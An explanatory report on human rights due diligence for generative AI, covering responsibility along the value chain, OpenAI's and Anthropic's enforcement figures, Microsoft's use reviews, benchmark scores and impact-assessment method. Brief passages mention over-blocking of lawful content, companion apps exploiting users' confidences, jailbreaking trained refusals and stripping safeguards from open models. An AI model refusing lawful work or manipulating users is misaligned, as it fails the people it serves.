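# How developers reduce the human rights risks of generative AI, what evidence shows it works, and which harms remain

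## Human rights risks from generative AI and who is responsible for them

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces content, such as text, speech, images, video or computer code, in response to a request. *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), a presentation by BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that advises companies on human rights, lists ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E and Microsoft Copilot among its examples. Developers first train a program called a model to learn the patterns in a very large body of text or images (pretraining). They then train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests (fine-tuning). The same model can afterwards draft a letter, summarise a medical record or screen job applicants, and its developer often does not know which of these uses its customers intend.

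A harm from technology counts as a human rights harm when it damages something that international human rights standards protect, such as privacy, equal treatment, physical safety, free expression or fair working conditions. The core list of these rights comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the two treaties that put it into legal form, and the basic labour standards of the International Labour Organization. This approach considers the effect on people, not the cost to the company. The person affected, called the rightsholder, need not be a user. When a paralegal drafts court papers with a chatbot, the paralegal is the user, but the client loses the case if the papers are wrong. A harm can also count even if the conduct was legal. For example, a program that imitates a living artist's style can take away that artist's income whether or not it breaks copyright law in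 a given country.

### The UN Guiding Principles and due diligence

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (UNGPs) are the standard that applies these rights to business. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the 31 principles in June 2011. They have three parts. States must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through laws, regulation and courts. Companies must respect human rights by not infringing them and by addressing harms they are involved in. People who are harmed must have access to remedy, such as an apology, compensation, restoration of what they lost, or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

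The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, whatever its size. It is a global standard of conduct, but the UNGPs create no new obligations under international law. Binding rules have to come from elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act.

A company meets its responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, an ongoing process with four steps. For example, a firm about to release an image generator would follow these steps.

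1. Assess. The firm works out whom the product could hurt and how, before launch and again at intervals afterwards. It consults the people at risk, or, where it cannot reach them, independent experts and civil society groups.
2. Act. It gives named staff the responsibility, the budget and the authority to change the product.
3. Track. It checks whether the changes worked, with numbers and with feedback from the people concerned.
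4. Communicate. It publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate.

A company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe, meaning those that are gravest, affect the most people or are hardest to put right. Due diligence can also help protect the company by showing that it took every reasonable step, but under the United Nations commentary, no company should assume that due diligence "automatically and fully" removes liability.

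The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) predate generative AI by more than a decade. The UN's human rights office launched its B-Tech Project in 2019 as a forum for consultation on how the UNGPs apply to digital technology, according to a United Nations policy brief (2024). After six months of research and consultation, the project published three papers on generative AI in November 2023, which shaped most later work on the subject. The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) summarizes them.

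The foundational paper argues that the UNGPs should be the basis for governing generative AI. It recommends that states combine regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements, and that states and companies focus on internationally agreed rights instead of each company's own list of values. The second paper, a taxonomy of harms, covers ten human rights that generative AI may damage (Lazzaro, 2024, *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, *Fortune*). The third surveys company practice. BSR worked with the UN on all three papers. Citing the survey, it says AI companies tend to write their own ethical principles instead of starting from human rights because many of their staff came from academia and few have any training in human rights.

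### Who does what in the value chain

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (February 2025) builds on this earlier work. It divides the value chain, the companies and people who make and use a generative AI product, into five groups.

| Actor | What it does | How harm can start there |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Collects, selects and labels data for training and testing | Leaves personal details or abusive images in the data; describes the data badly; underpays the people who label it |
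| Foundation model developer | Trains, tests and releases the general-purpose model | Tests too narrowly; releases the model in a form that lets others strip out its safeguards |
| Downstream developer | Builds an app or feature on top of the model | Designs for a harmful purpose; installs weak filters; offers no way to report a problem |
| Deployer | Puts the product in front of customers, staff or the public | Uses it where mistakes are costly; does not train staff or check results |
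| Individual user | Writes the prompts and acts on the answers | Abuses the tool, or trusts it too much |

One company can fill several of these roles. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the model developer, the downstream developer and the deployer, and it supplies some of the data as well. In business software the roles usually fall to different firms. BSR imagines a laboratory that sells access to its model, a software company that builds a tool on it for summarising meetings, and a drug company that buys the tool for its employees. The laboratory may never learn that the drug company exists. (BSR left the makers of chips and the owners of data centres out of its map, although it acknowledges that they raise human rights questions too.)

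In practice, the organization closest to a harm rarely has both the knowledge and the money to address it. The developer knows how the model works, while the deployer sees what goes wrong in use and may have neither the engineers to fix it nor a contact at the developer. The deployer can still have to pay damages. A tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount.

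The UN B-Tech Project expects thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced models to provide an important basis for managing risk along the whole chain. BSR is more cautious and doubts that full mitigation at the level of the model is possible or even desirable. It gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which a children's learning app should never produce but a thriller writer may well need. The two positions can be reconciled, because BSR's argument concerns only blanket limits on what a model may produce. Developers are still responsible for checking their training data, screening their customers, warning them about known weaknesses and thinking carefully before releasing a model that anyone can download and alter.

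BSR's members include more than 100 of the world's largest technology companies, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and its assessment draws partly on its earlier, unpublished studies of AI products. Its map of the value chain is still useful because anyone can check it against how products are made, but its judgements about who is responsible to whom, and for what, need more caution.

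### Causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The UNGPs distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm, and its duties depend on which applies. A company causes a harm when its own actions are enough to bring it about. BSR's example is a firm that designs a biased recruiting tool and uses it to turn away minority applicants. A company contributes to a harm when it enables or encourages someone else to cause it, or makes it easier for them to do so. A company is directly linked to a harm when it neither causes nor contributes to it, but the harm is connected to its products or services through a business relationship.

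A company that causes a harm must stop causing it. A company that contributes to a harm must stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm, to reduce any remaining harm. Both must provide remedy or cooperate in providing it. A company that is only linked to a harm should use any leverage it has, and consider ending the relationship if it has none and cannot get any. It does not have to provide remedy itself.

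BSR traces one kind of fake intimate image from the data supplier to the user, and the example shows how quickly these categories become hard to apply. Someone uses an image generator to join the faces of real children to nude bodies. The data supplier had left abuse images in its dataset, or had mixed photographs of children with sexual material, so the model could learn to combine the two. The model developer had done some safety training but had not asked testers to try hard to make the model produce such images. The app maker had not installed a filter to catch the request, and the deployer had not provided a way to report the result. The user typed the prompt and distributed the images.

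The user clearly causes this harm. The app maker contributes to it, because it could foresee the abuse and did nothing effective to prevent it. BSR reaches the same conclusion about a general image app without safeguards against nude pictures of real people. The model developer's responsibility is less clear, because it took one precaution and skipped another. The data supplier arguably contributed too, but if it had cleaned its data carefully, it would at most be linked to the harm. If the app is instead designed to "undress" people in photographs, BSR treats its maker as a cause of the harm rather than a contributor, because the app violates privacy and dignity when it works exactly as intended.

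A company's conduct can also change its place on this spectrum. In BSR's reading, a company that carried out due diligence and put adequate safeguards in place will in most cases be only linked to a later harm, rather than having contributed to it, so it has no duty to help with remedy. A good argument for this reading is that it rewards prevention and treats a careful developer differently from a reckless one, even if the same criminal used both their products.

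The company is usually the first to judge whether its own safeguards are "adequate", and it is often the only one with the data to do so. The child in the picture has suffered the same injury whichever way the company judges, and if every company in the chain is found to be merely linked to the harm, only an anonymous user owes the child remedy. States still have their own duty to provide courts and other routes to redress. But much depends on whether safeguards work, not just on whether a company has them.

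The scheme is even harder to apply to models that anyone can download. People have altered open image models such as Stable Diffusion to remove the protections, and the original developer can then do almost nothing, because its leverage was greatest before release. An earlier UN B-Tech Project paper on harm that third parties do with a company's technology counts design, promotion, selling and licensing among the activities through which a company can contribute to that harm. On that view, companies should assess both the decision to release a model openly and the advertising for an app.

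### The kinds of harm

BSR groups eighteen main risks under six headings. Equality and nondiscrimination covers a hiring tool that marks down women and an image generator that draws every chief executive as a white man. It also covers poor service. For example, a chatbot that gives Palestinian Arabic speakers more wrong answers about public benefits than it gives other people can keep them from money they are owed. Access to information covers false answers, deliberate disinformation, and large numbers of synthetic pictures that make it harder to trust real ones. Privacy covers leaks of personal data, the use of AI to analyse surveillance footage, and sexual images made without consent.

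Risks to economic, social and cultural rights include job losses, the use of artists' work without payment, and fraud. Risks to bodily integrity include incitement to violence, the imitation of a relative's voice to lure someone to a place where they can be attacked, and failures in critical systems such as the power supply. For the last category, freedom of thought and opinion, the concern is that people who rely on a chatbot for everything will reason less for themselves, or that a companion app will remember what users confide in it and use that to sell them things.

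BSR's list of eighteen risks has no separate heading for freedom of expression and does not include over-blocking, the refusal or removal of lawful and harmless content. BSR notes elsewhere that a filter can block too much, but the omission matters because the list is meant to guide safeguards, and safeguards cause over-blocking.

### What developers do about it

Companies usually call their work on these problems "responsible AI". BSR's *Overview of the Responsible AI Practitioner Guides* uses the term for activities ranging from guiding principles and risk assessments to technical audits and public disclosure. Seven measures matter most for reducing human rights risks.

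A usage policy sets the developer's rules for what users and customers may not do with the system. It works only if someone looks for violations and acts on them, for example by closing accounts. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how a product or company may harm people's rights. It is part of the assessment step of due diligence and should lead to changes in the product.

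Two measures, trained refusal and content filtering, work on the system itself. In trained refusal, developers fine-tune the model to decline certain requests. Users can sometimes get around this with cleverly worded prompts, a practice called jailbreaking. A content filter is a separate program that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those that break the rules. A company can update the filter without retraining the model, but any filter will miss some harmful material and block some harmless material.

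Consultation means asking people a product may affect, or organisations that represent them, what could go wrong and what they would want done. Labelling marks content as AI-made, with a visible notice or a hidden signal (a watermark) that software can detect. It can help a voter who wonders whether a recording is real, but it does much less for a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body, because the picture humiliates her even when every viewer knows it is fake.

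A complaint channel lets people report a harm and ask the company to put it right. Under the UNGPs, the people a channel is meant for must know about it, trust it and be able to use it. BSR recommends placing it inside the product, which is convenient for users, but a person who appears in a fake image may have no account and would need another way to complain.

### Four levels of evidence

Companies and their critics often have different kinds of evidence in mind when they argue about whether such measures work. It helps to separate four levels of evidence.

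1. A commitment exists. The app maker's policy bans sexual images of real people.
2. The company carries it out. It has installed a filter, staff review reports, and it closes the accounts of people who break the rule.
3. The system behaves better. Testers who try to make such images succeed less often than before.
4. Fewer people suffer harm. The number of people who find fake sexual images of themselves goes down. This is outcome evidence.

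The scale is a working tool and not part of the UNGPs, but it is consistent with Principle 20, under which companies should track how effective their response is, drawing on feedback from the people affected.

A developer's commitments, their execution, the resulting system behaviour and the number of victims each need separate evidence. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that rates large companies, describes a growing rift between AI principles and responsible practice. Even when a company runs its filter faithfully, the filter may miss most of what it should catch. It is hardest to show that better behaviour leads to fewer victims. If one app starts to refuse harmful requests, its users may move to another app or to a downloaded model with no safeguards, and test results then improve while the number of victims stays the same.

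Some outcomes are also hard to assess. BSR points out that investigators may be able to count the victims of scams that use generative AI, and perhaps one day the amount of AI-made misinformation online, but that it is much harder to find out how much this misinformation changes people's beliefs. A measure that lacks outcome evidence may therefore still work, but nobody yet knows how much good it does.

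On this scale, a "promising practice" is a measure that a company carries out and that has some evidence of improving system behaviour, but no evidence yet about outcomes. A published policy alone does not qualify. Consultations and complaint channels do not act on the model directly, so they need evidence of an identifiable change instead, such as a feature the company withdrew after a consultation or an image it took down because the person in it complained.

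## What companies report about their safeguards, and how outside raters score them

Most of the public evidence on safeguards comes from the companies that run them. They publish their rules, describe how they enforce them, and sometimes report how many accounts they have closed and how many products they have reviewed. These documents can show that a commitment exists and that staff carry it out, the first two of the four levels of evidence. Outside raters rely largely on the same documents, so their scores mostly measure what a company has chosen to disclose.

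### A usage policy in operation

OpenAI told the human rights organisation Amnesty International in April 2026 that its policies prohibit using its products in ways that interfere with human rights, according to Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026). A rule that broad needs a procedure behind it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) sets one out, and OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, adds detail. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.)

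If someone uses ChatGPT to write messages for a romance scam, automated systems may detect it first. OpenAI uses classifiers, which sort text and images into categories such as harassment, self-harm or violence, along with blocklists and reasoning models. For images, it also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal pictures. Human investigators also look for particular kinds of abuse, including fraud. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

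People outside the company can also start the process by using the reporting option in ChatGPT or a web form that OpenAI provides for anyone to fill in. Reporting helps most when the person complaining has seen the content inside the product. Victims of romance scams usually don't know whether a program wrote the messages, or which one, so the company depends on its own detection for that kind of harm.

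OpenAI's staff may then review what the systems or the reports have flagged. In 2024, trained staff typically identified the violations that could lead to a user losing their account through manual review. Reviewers first checked the content against OpenAI's own terms, and considered the law only if the terms allowed the content and someone had alleged that it was illegal. As a result, all the moderation that OpenAI began on its own initiative that year was based on its terms. Social media companies also rely mainly on their own terms. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions.

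Companies' own rules set most of the limits that people might expect the law to set, and companies can change those rules. Amnesty International gives the example of Meta, which in November 2024 opened its Llama model to US national security agencies and defence contractors, although its published rules had prohibited such uses.

If the reviewers find a violation, OpenAI's response depends on how serious it is, what the law requires and whether the user has done it before. OpenAI can send a warning, stop the user from sharing a conversation, hide a customised version of ChatGPT from other people, or close the account. An automated system records each account's violations and sends warnings that further misuse may lead to the account being closed. For the worst material, such as images of child sexual abuse, OpenAI can close the account without taking the lesser steps first, and it reports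 the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

Users can appeal to OpenAI by email or through its support service, and in 2024 a human reviewed appeals from users who had lost their accounts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asks people to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Appeals protect users the company has punished, who may be innocent, but people harmed by the content have only the reporting form.

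CCDH, a campaign group against online hate, tested that form in September 2025. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account in the name of a 13-year-old girl from Dublin, held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* records that OpenAI answered one within two weeks. The sample is small and comes from a single account, and a reviewer may see a report even if nobody replies. OpenAI may also have improved since, and it now promises on its own page to tell people, "as appropriate", whether it acted on their report. But someone who hears nothing cannot know whether to wait or to seek help elsewhere.

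### What the counts of bans and appeals can show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans and appeals in *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and two later editions of the same page, from January 2026 and July 2026. The last column below is calculated from those totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
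| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The totals do not show whether misuse grew or detection improved, because they also include bans for breaching the terms of service and for opening an account in a country Anthropic does not serve. Its pages of February and August 2025 described enforcement of the usage policy alone, while those of 2026 add the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to fraudsters or harassers and how many to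 ordinary people in unsupported countries.

Successful appeals grew about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Either Anthropic made more mistakes or it became more willing to admit them. The owners of 42,000 accounts lost access to Claude until Anthropic reversed its decision, and some may have depended on it for work. The true number of mistaken bans is probably higher, because some people with a good case may not have appealed. But the 11% doesn't apply to all 11.4 million accounts, because people who know they broke the rules and operators of fake accounts, who can open new ones, have little reason to appeal.

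For a rough comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them under the DSA. Anthropic's lower rate does not prove that its bans are more accurate, because the EU figure covers removed or hidden posts as well as closed accounts, and because a company that reviews appeals carelessly would also have a low rate.

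Counts of reports of child sexual abuse material are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, while Anthropic sent 15,079. The gap may reflect differences in the number of users, what the products can do with images, how hard each company looks, or how much abuse takes place. Hash-matching, which finds only images already catalogued, produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, and a classifier for new material produced 2,018. The figures are good evidence that both companies run their detection systems and pass on what they find, but they include no estimate of what the systems missed.

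OpenAI's main transparency page has no totals for bans or appeals, but the company publishes data on its moderation in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how it counts. If it removes an item and also closes the account, it records two actions. It files warnings under the heading for suspensions of service, so the figure under that heading overstates how many people it suspended. Complaints appear under the category the complainant chose, even if reviewers found a different problem or none. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable with those of other services, or even with its own data from other years.

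None of these figures measures outcomes. If a company closes twice as many scammers' accounts as the year before, there may be twice as many scammers, or the same number may have become easier to catch. Finding out whether fewer people lost money would require data on victims, such as surveys or police records. Even to estimate what share of scammers a company catches, outsiders would need to check a random sample of the conversations its systems let through. Privacy is a serious obstacle, so companies might reasonably prefer to give access only to a few vetted auditors.

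### Microsoft's categories of use

Bans follow misuse, but companies can also review products beforehand. Microsoft has described its reviews in more detail than most, in a report to a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI. Participating companies answer a common set of questions about how they find, test and manage risks, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes their answers. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes three categories of use that call for special treatment.

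- Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, usually on whether and how Microsoft may develop or deploy the system. An internal body, the Office of Responsible AI, defines them and updates the list from time to time.
- Sensitive uses could seriously affect people or society, for example their opportunities in life, their physical safety or their human rights. The team responsible must notify the Office of Responsible AI and go through additional steps.
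- Unsupported uses are ones that Microsoft can reasonably foresee but did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

For example, if Microsoft built a meeting summariser to help employers decide whom to promote, this would count as a sensitive use because it would affect people's opportunities. If Microsoft built the tool only to summarise meetings, but could foresee that some managers would use the summaries to judge their staff, that use would be unsupported.

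The "sensitive uses" category comes close to the standard in the UN Guiding Principles, since it is based on a product's effect on people, including those who never use it. Unsupported uses are a weaker protection. To identify them, a team has to imagine how a product could go wrong, which is worth doing, but the result may be only advice that a busy customer never reads, leaving the manager's staff dependent on the manager's good sense.

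Microsoft's firmest promise is to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. This promise is part of its framework for the most capable models, which in April 2025 tracked help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft handles discrimination and invasion of privacy through its review of sensitive uses instead, for which the same report mentions additional governance steps but no commitment to pause.

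Microsoft uses one AI model to play a hostile user interacting with the product and another to judge the results, and it checks the second model's accuracy against human judgements. Its report also acknowledges that many widely used tests carry over poorly to real-world settings and cover fewer languages than the products do. A company has little to gain from such admissions, which makes them more believable than its praise for its programme. Given these limits, even Microsoft can't be sure from a good internal test score how a product will behave in use, particularly for people who write in a language that the tests neglect.

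Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for its products. The standard now has core requirements and further ones for particular situations, and it applies to models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Microsoft says it rebuilt the standard because AI is advancing and spreading quickly. It also stresses the growth of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent's risks depend on which tools it can reach and what it has stored in memory, so testing the model alone misses many of them. Microsoft says it is moving from checks at release towards continuous oversight.

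Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, over 30% of them about agents. It also conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release. About 30% of the sensitive-use cases came from staff who build custom systems for customers, which is encouraging because developers doing custom work can learn what the customer intends. Microsoft also introduced a policy on sensitive interactions for its consumer chatbots, with measures against self-harm and extra protection for adolescents, and wrote incident response plans for 13 kinds of problem.

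The review figures show a process that runs at scale, but a count of reviews doesn't show how many of the 450 sensitive uses Microsoft refused or altered, or whether the changes remained effective after release. Those outcomes matter more to the people these products might harm.

### Scorecards from outside the companies

The broadest scorecard is the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, from about January 2026. It covers 200 of the world's most influential technology companies, including chip makers, telecom operators, software firms and social media platforms. Researchers searched each company's public disclosures for evidence of several practices.

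| What the company has shown publicly | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Its own AI principles | 77 |
| Respect for human rights as part of those principles | 41 |
| Commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems | 0 |

Companies disclose less the closer the subject gets to AI's effects on people. AI principles are easy to publish and commit a company to little, yet most of the 200 companies still have none, including Oracle, Spotify and Uber. The number with principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Growth is slowing, however, with nine companies publishing principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 the year before.

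The zero in the last row partly reflects the benchmark's method, which credits only what a company discloses publicly, so a thorough but unpublished assessment counts the same as none. In addition, many of the 200 companies make hardware or run networks and do not develop generative AI. But even the companies that claimed to carry out suitable assessments rarely disclosed which groups they had considered or what they had found, so they fell short of the reporting that due diligence requires.

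Comparisons between years also need caution. The Alliance found formal AI governance structures, such as ethics committees, at 41 companies in 2024, but only 24 companies explained their internal governance in the later edition. It seems unlikely that so many firms dissolved their committees within a year. The Alliance has tightened its criteria, and it is easier to show that a committee exists than to explain what it does.

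Scores can also be used to put pressure on companies. In 2022, a coalition of investors and civil society groups convened by the Alliance began asking 44 technology companies to publish AI principles. Within about a year and a half, 19 had done so, and some said the coalition had caused or hastened their decision. This makes some effect likely, but the Alliance is judging its own campaign, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how many would have published anyway. The coalition now includes 64 investors who manage $11.3 trillion, and since 2024 it has also asked for impact assessments and evidence of how companies apply their principles. By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies it had approached since 2022 had responded in some way. The largest American cloud companies were among the hardest to bring into a dialogue, which suggests that investors have the least influence over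 the most important companies.

Ranking Digital Rights scores fewer companies in more depth. It examines their policies on governance, freedom of expression and privacy, service by service, and averages the results. Microsoft came first among digital platforms in the 2025 index with 50% overall, scoring 59% for governance, 52% for privacy and 44% for freedom of expression (Ranking Digital Rights, *Microsoft Corp*, 2025).

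Microsoft, the top-ranked company, earned half the available marks, and some of the marks it missed bear directly on generative AI. It had committed to respecting human rights in its generative AI but had not extended the commitment to all its other AI systems. It published a clear account of how it assesses the effects of government regulation on its users' rights, but disclosed much less about the effects of its own algorithms. It did not disclose whether it assesses how enforcing its own terms affects human rights. This matters because mistaken bans and over-blocking can violate rights.

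The index is less useful as a guide to chatbots. It scored four Microsoft services, Bing, LinkedIn, OneDrive and Skype, and covered only policies in force on 1 August 2024, before the changes Microsoft describes in its 2026 report. Companies also score well for clear policies, which do not guarantee good conduct. Microsoft ranked behind X, ByteDance and Alphabet on freedom of expression, but this does not show that people are safer from abuse on X than on LinkedIn.

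### Does a usage policy shift the burden to users?

Amnesty International objects to developers relying on usage policies at all. It argues that these policies ask people to use a product responsibly and, "without enforceability", shift the burden from the company to the user, while the company avoids responsibility for how it designs and releases the product. Amnesty based its briefing on academic research, press investigations, civil society reports and the companies' own documents. It wrote to ten companies, and five had replied by publication. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI were among those that had not.

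Amnesty is right that a rule does little without enforcement, but Anthropic and OpenAI do enforce their rules, at least on services they host themselves. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in six months, though many of the closures may have had nothing to do with human rights. In the same six months, OpenAI sent NCMEC more than 126,000 reports, which can lead to police investigations. CCDH's unanswered reports are a reason to doubt that the companies enforce their rules well.

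Usage policies are hard to enforce on models that people can download. Meta replied to Amnesty with a list of links, including one to its acceptable use policy for Llama. But when someone runs Llama on their own computer, Meta has no account to close and can't filter the prompts. It could sue over a breach of the licence, but only if it found out. As Amnesty argues, the policy then relies almost entirely on the user's good faith.

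Amnesty's point about design is harder to answer with enforcement figures, because many harms occur without a user breaking the rules. Banning more accounts would not stop an image generator from producing stereotyped pictures for users who have done nothing wrong, or a developer from collecting personal data to train a model that has no users yet.

Developers reply that usage policies are only one layer of protection. OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that gather large amounts of personal information from its training data, and that it trains its models to refuse requests for private details about individuals. Microsoft reports that it conducts reviews before release. These are design decisions, so the charge that companies take no responsibility for design goes too far. But Amnesty did not verify OpenAI's statements, and Microsoft reports on its own reviews. These descriptions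 cannot settle the main dispute, which is whether the measures work.

European law may soon provide an outside check. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which put it in the strictest class under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's risks, give access to data and undergo independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). An auditor could examine whether reviewers read the reports they receive and how often they make wrong decisions, neither of which can be learned from the published totals. However, the duties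 apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. They may not cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web, and people get much of the advice they seek from chatbots in such conversations.

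## Published human rights impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is meant to find a product's harms early enough to prevent them. Consultants have done many for AI companies, but the companies usually keep the full reports private. Outsiders therefore know the method mainly from the consultants' guides and a few published examples.

### How an assessment is done

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) is a guide for staff who work on responsible AI. It counts an assessment as human rights-based if the assessors consider all internationally recognised rights, rank harms by their effect on people, pay particular attention to vulnerable groups and consult those affected where they can. A typical assessment has seven steps, but the guide sets no fixed procedure.

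1. Scope. The assessors decide what to examine, which could be a model, a feature, a country or a single sale. They also win the cooperation of the teams that will have to supply information and act on the results.
2. Map of affected people. They list users, people who appear in the data or the outputs, and people about whom someone will use the product to make decisions. To find vulnerable groups, BSR asks whom the law treats worse, whom custom treats worse, whom poverty or similar circumstances hold back, and who has to stay hidden, such as undocumented migrants.
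3. List of harms. They go through the rights one by one and ask how the product could damage each. One harm can lead to another. If a chatbot reveals where someone lives, that person loses privacy and may then suffer a physical attack.
4. Severity and likelihood. They score each harm on the three parts of severity, which BSR calls "scale" (gravity), "scope" (number affected) and "remediability". They then estimate how likely the harm is.
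5. The company's connection. They decide whether the company would cause the harm, contribute to it or only be linked to it. A failure to act counts as well as an action, according to BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*.
6. Recommendations. They propose changes to the product, to its terms of sale or to the choice of customers, depending on the severity of the harm and the company's power to prevent it.
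7. Follow-up. The company assigns each recommendation to someone, checks whether the change worked, and repeats the assessment when the product or its market changes.

Under the UN Guiding Principles (UNGPs), a product's benefits do not cancel its harms, so a company can't excuse a privacy violation by pointing to the students its chatbot has helped. BSR acknowledges that the method relies more on judgement than on measurement and does not replace technical tests.

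### An illustrative ranking

Suppose a firm is about to release a tool that edits uploaded photographs, and assessors find two harms. Some users will upload a picture of a classmate or colleague and ask the tool to remove the clothes. Others will ask for a professional portrait of themselves, and the tool will lighten dark skin or make women look younger and less senior. This example is invented, as are the scores below, where 5 is the worst.

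| | Fake intimate images | Biased professional portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 5 | 2 |
| Number affected | 2 | 4 |
| Difficulty of repair | 5 | 2 |
| Severity (sum of the three) | 12 | 8 |
| Likelihood | 4 | 5 |

The biased portraits affect more people and are almost certain to occur, but a user can discard a portrait they dislike, whereas a woman shown in a fake intimate image cannot delete the copies other people have saved. She may not use the tool herself, so a survey of its customers would miss her.

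Many firms multiply severity by likelihood to get a single risk score, which here is 48 for the intimate images and 40 for the portraits. If the firm installs a weak filter that lowers the likelihood of intimate images from 4 to 3, their score drops to 36 and the portraits move to the top of the list, although each fake intimate image does as much damage as before. This fits badly with Principle 24 of the UNGPs, which puts the most severe harms first. It is safer to rank by severity first and use likelihood to choose between harms of similar severity.

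Under that ranking, the firm should not release the tool until testers can rarely get it to undress a real person, and it should let people without an account report images. It still has to fix the bias in the portraits, but it could launch with a warning about that bias, test the tool on faces of many skin tones and ages, and set a date for the fix.

The scores can also change. BSR warns of cumulative harm, in which individually minor effects become serious through repetition, such as when an image generator keeps reproducing gender stereotypes. If recruitment sites adopted the portrait feature, its bias could affect who gets an interview, and a gravity score of 2 would be too low.

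Measures that prevent one harm may restrict another right. For example, a filter that blocks all nudity would stop a painter from editing a painting of a nude model. BSR applies tests from human rights law to such conflicts. A restriction must address a specific threat, be the least intrusive way to do so, and not discriminate. Blocking edits that undress identifiable people meets these tests more easily than banning all nudity. A filter that blocked pictures of women in swimwear but allowed pictures of men in swimwear would fail the discrimination test.

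### BSR's assessment of the industry

In its February 2025 assessment, BSR applied the method to the whole generative AI value chain. It used its own unpublished studies, desk research and interviews with companies at every point in the chain. For the views of affected people, it relied on academics, practitioners and digital rights organisations.

Because the harms could affect billions of people, BSR could judge only in general terms how serious each one was and how hard it would be to repair. It did not estimate how likely each harm was. A developer therefore can't set its priorities from BSR's list and still needs to score the risks of its own product. BSR's findings about which companies can fix which problems are more useful.

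Mistakes in training data are expensive to correct later because the developer may have to retrain the model. BSR therefore wants developers to use their purchasing power to make data suppliers respect privacy, choose representative material and document what they sell. Other problems require action from several companies. To stop a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, the app maker may have to update its filter, the model developer fine-tune the model again, and the data supplier clean its datasets. BSR recommends that these companies set up ways to contact one another about such problems. At present, an app maker with no direct relationship to the model developer may struggle to get the information it needs to design a safeguard.

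BSR doubts that risks can be fully mitigated within the foundation model, because developers rarely know what customers will build and so have little basis for targeted safeguards. This argument is persuasive for violent language or medical advice, where whether an answer does harm depends on the context. It is much weaker for sexual images of children, which no customer can legitimately need. A developer doesn't have to know who its customers are to remove such material from an image model's training data and test whether the model can still produce it.

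The argument also suits BSR members Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop foundation models. BSR thanks staff of Google and OpenAI for their input, as well as people from two civil society groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. These ties do not make the reasoning wrong, and they probably gave BSR access to engineers and product teams that an outsider would not have had. But BSR assessed an industry rather than a named product, so no particular company had to answer for a finding.

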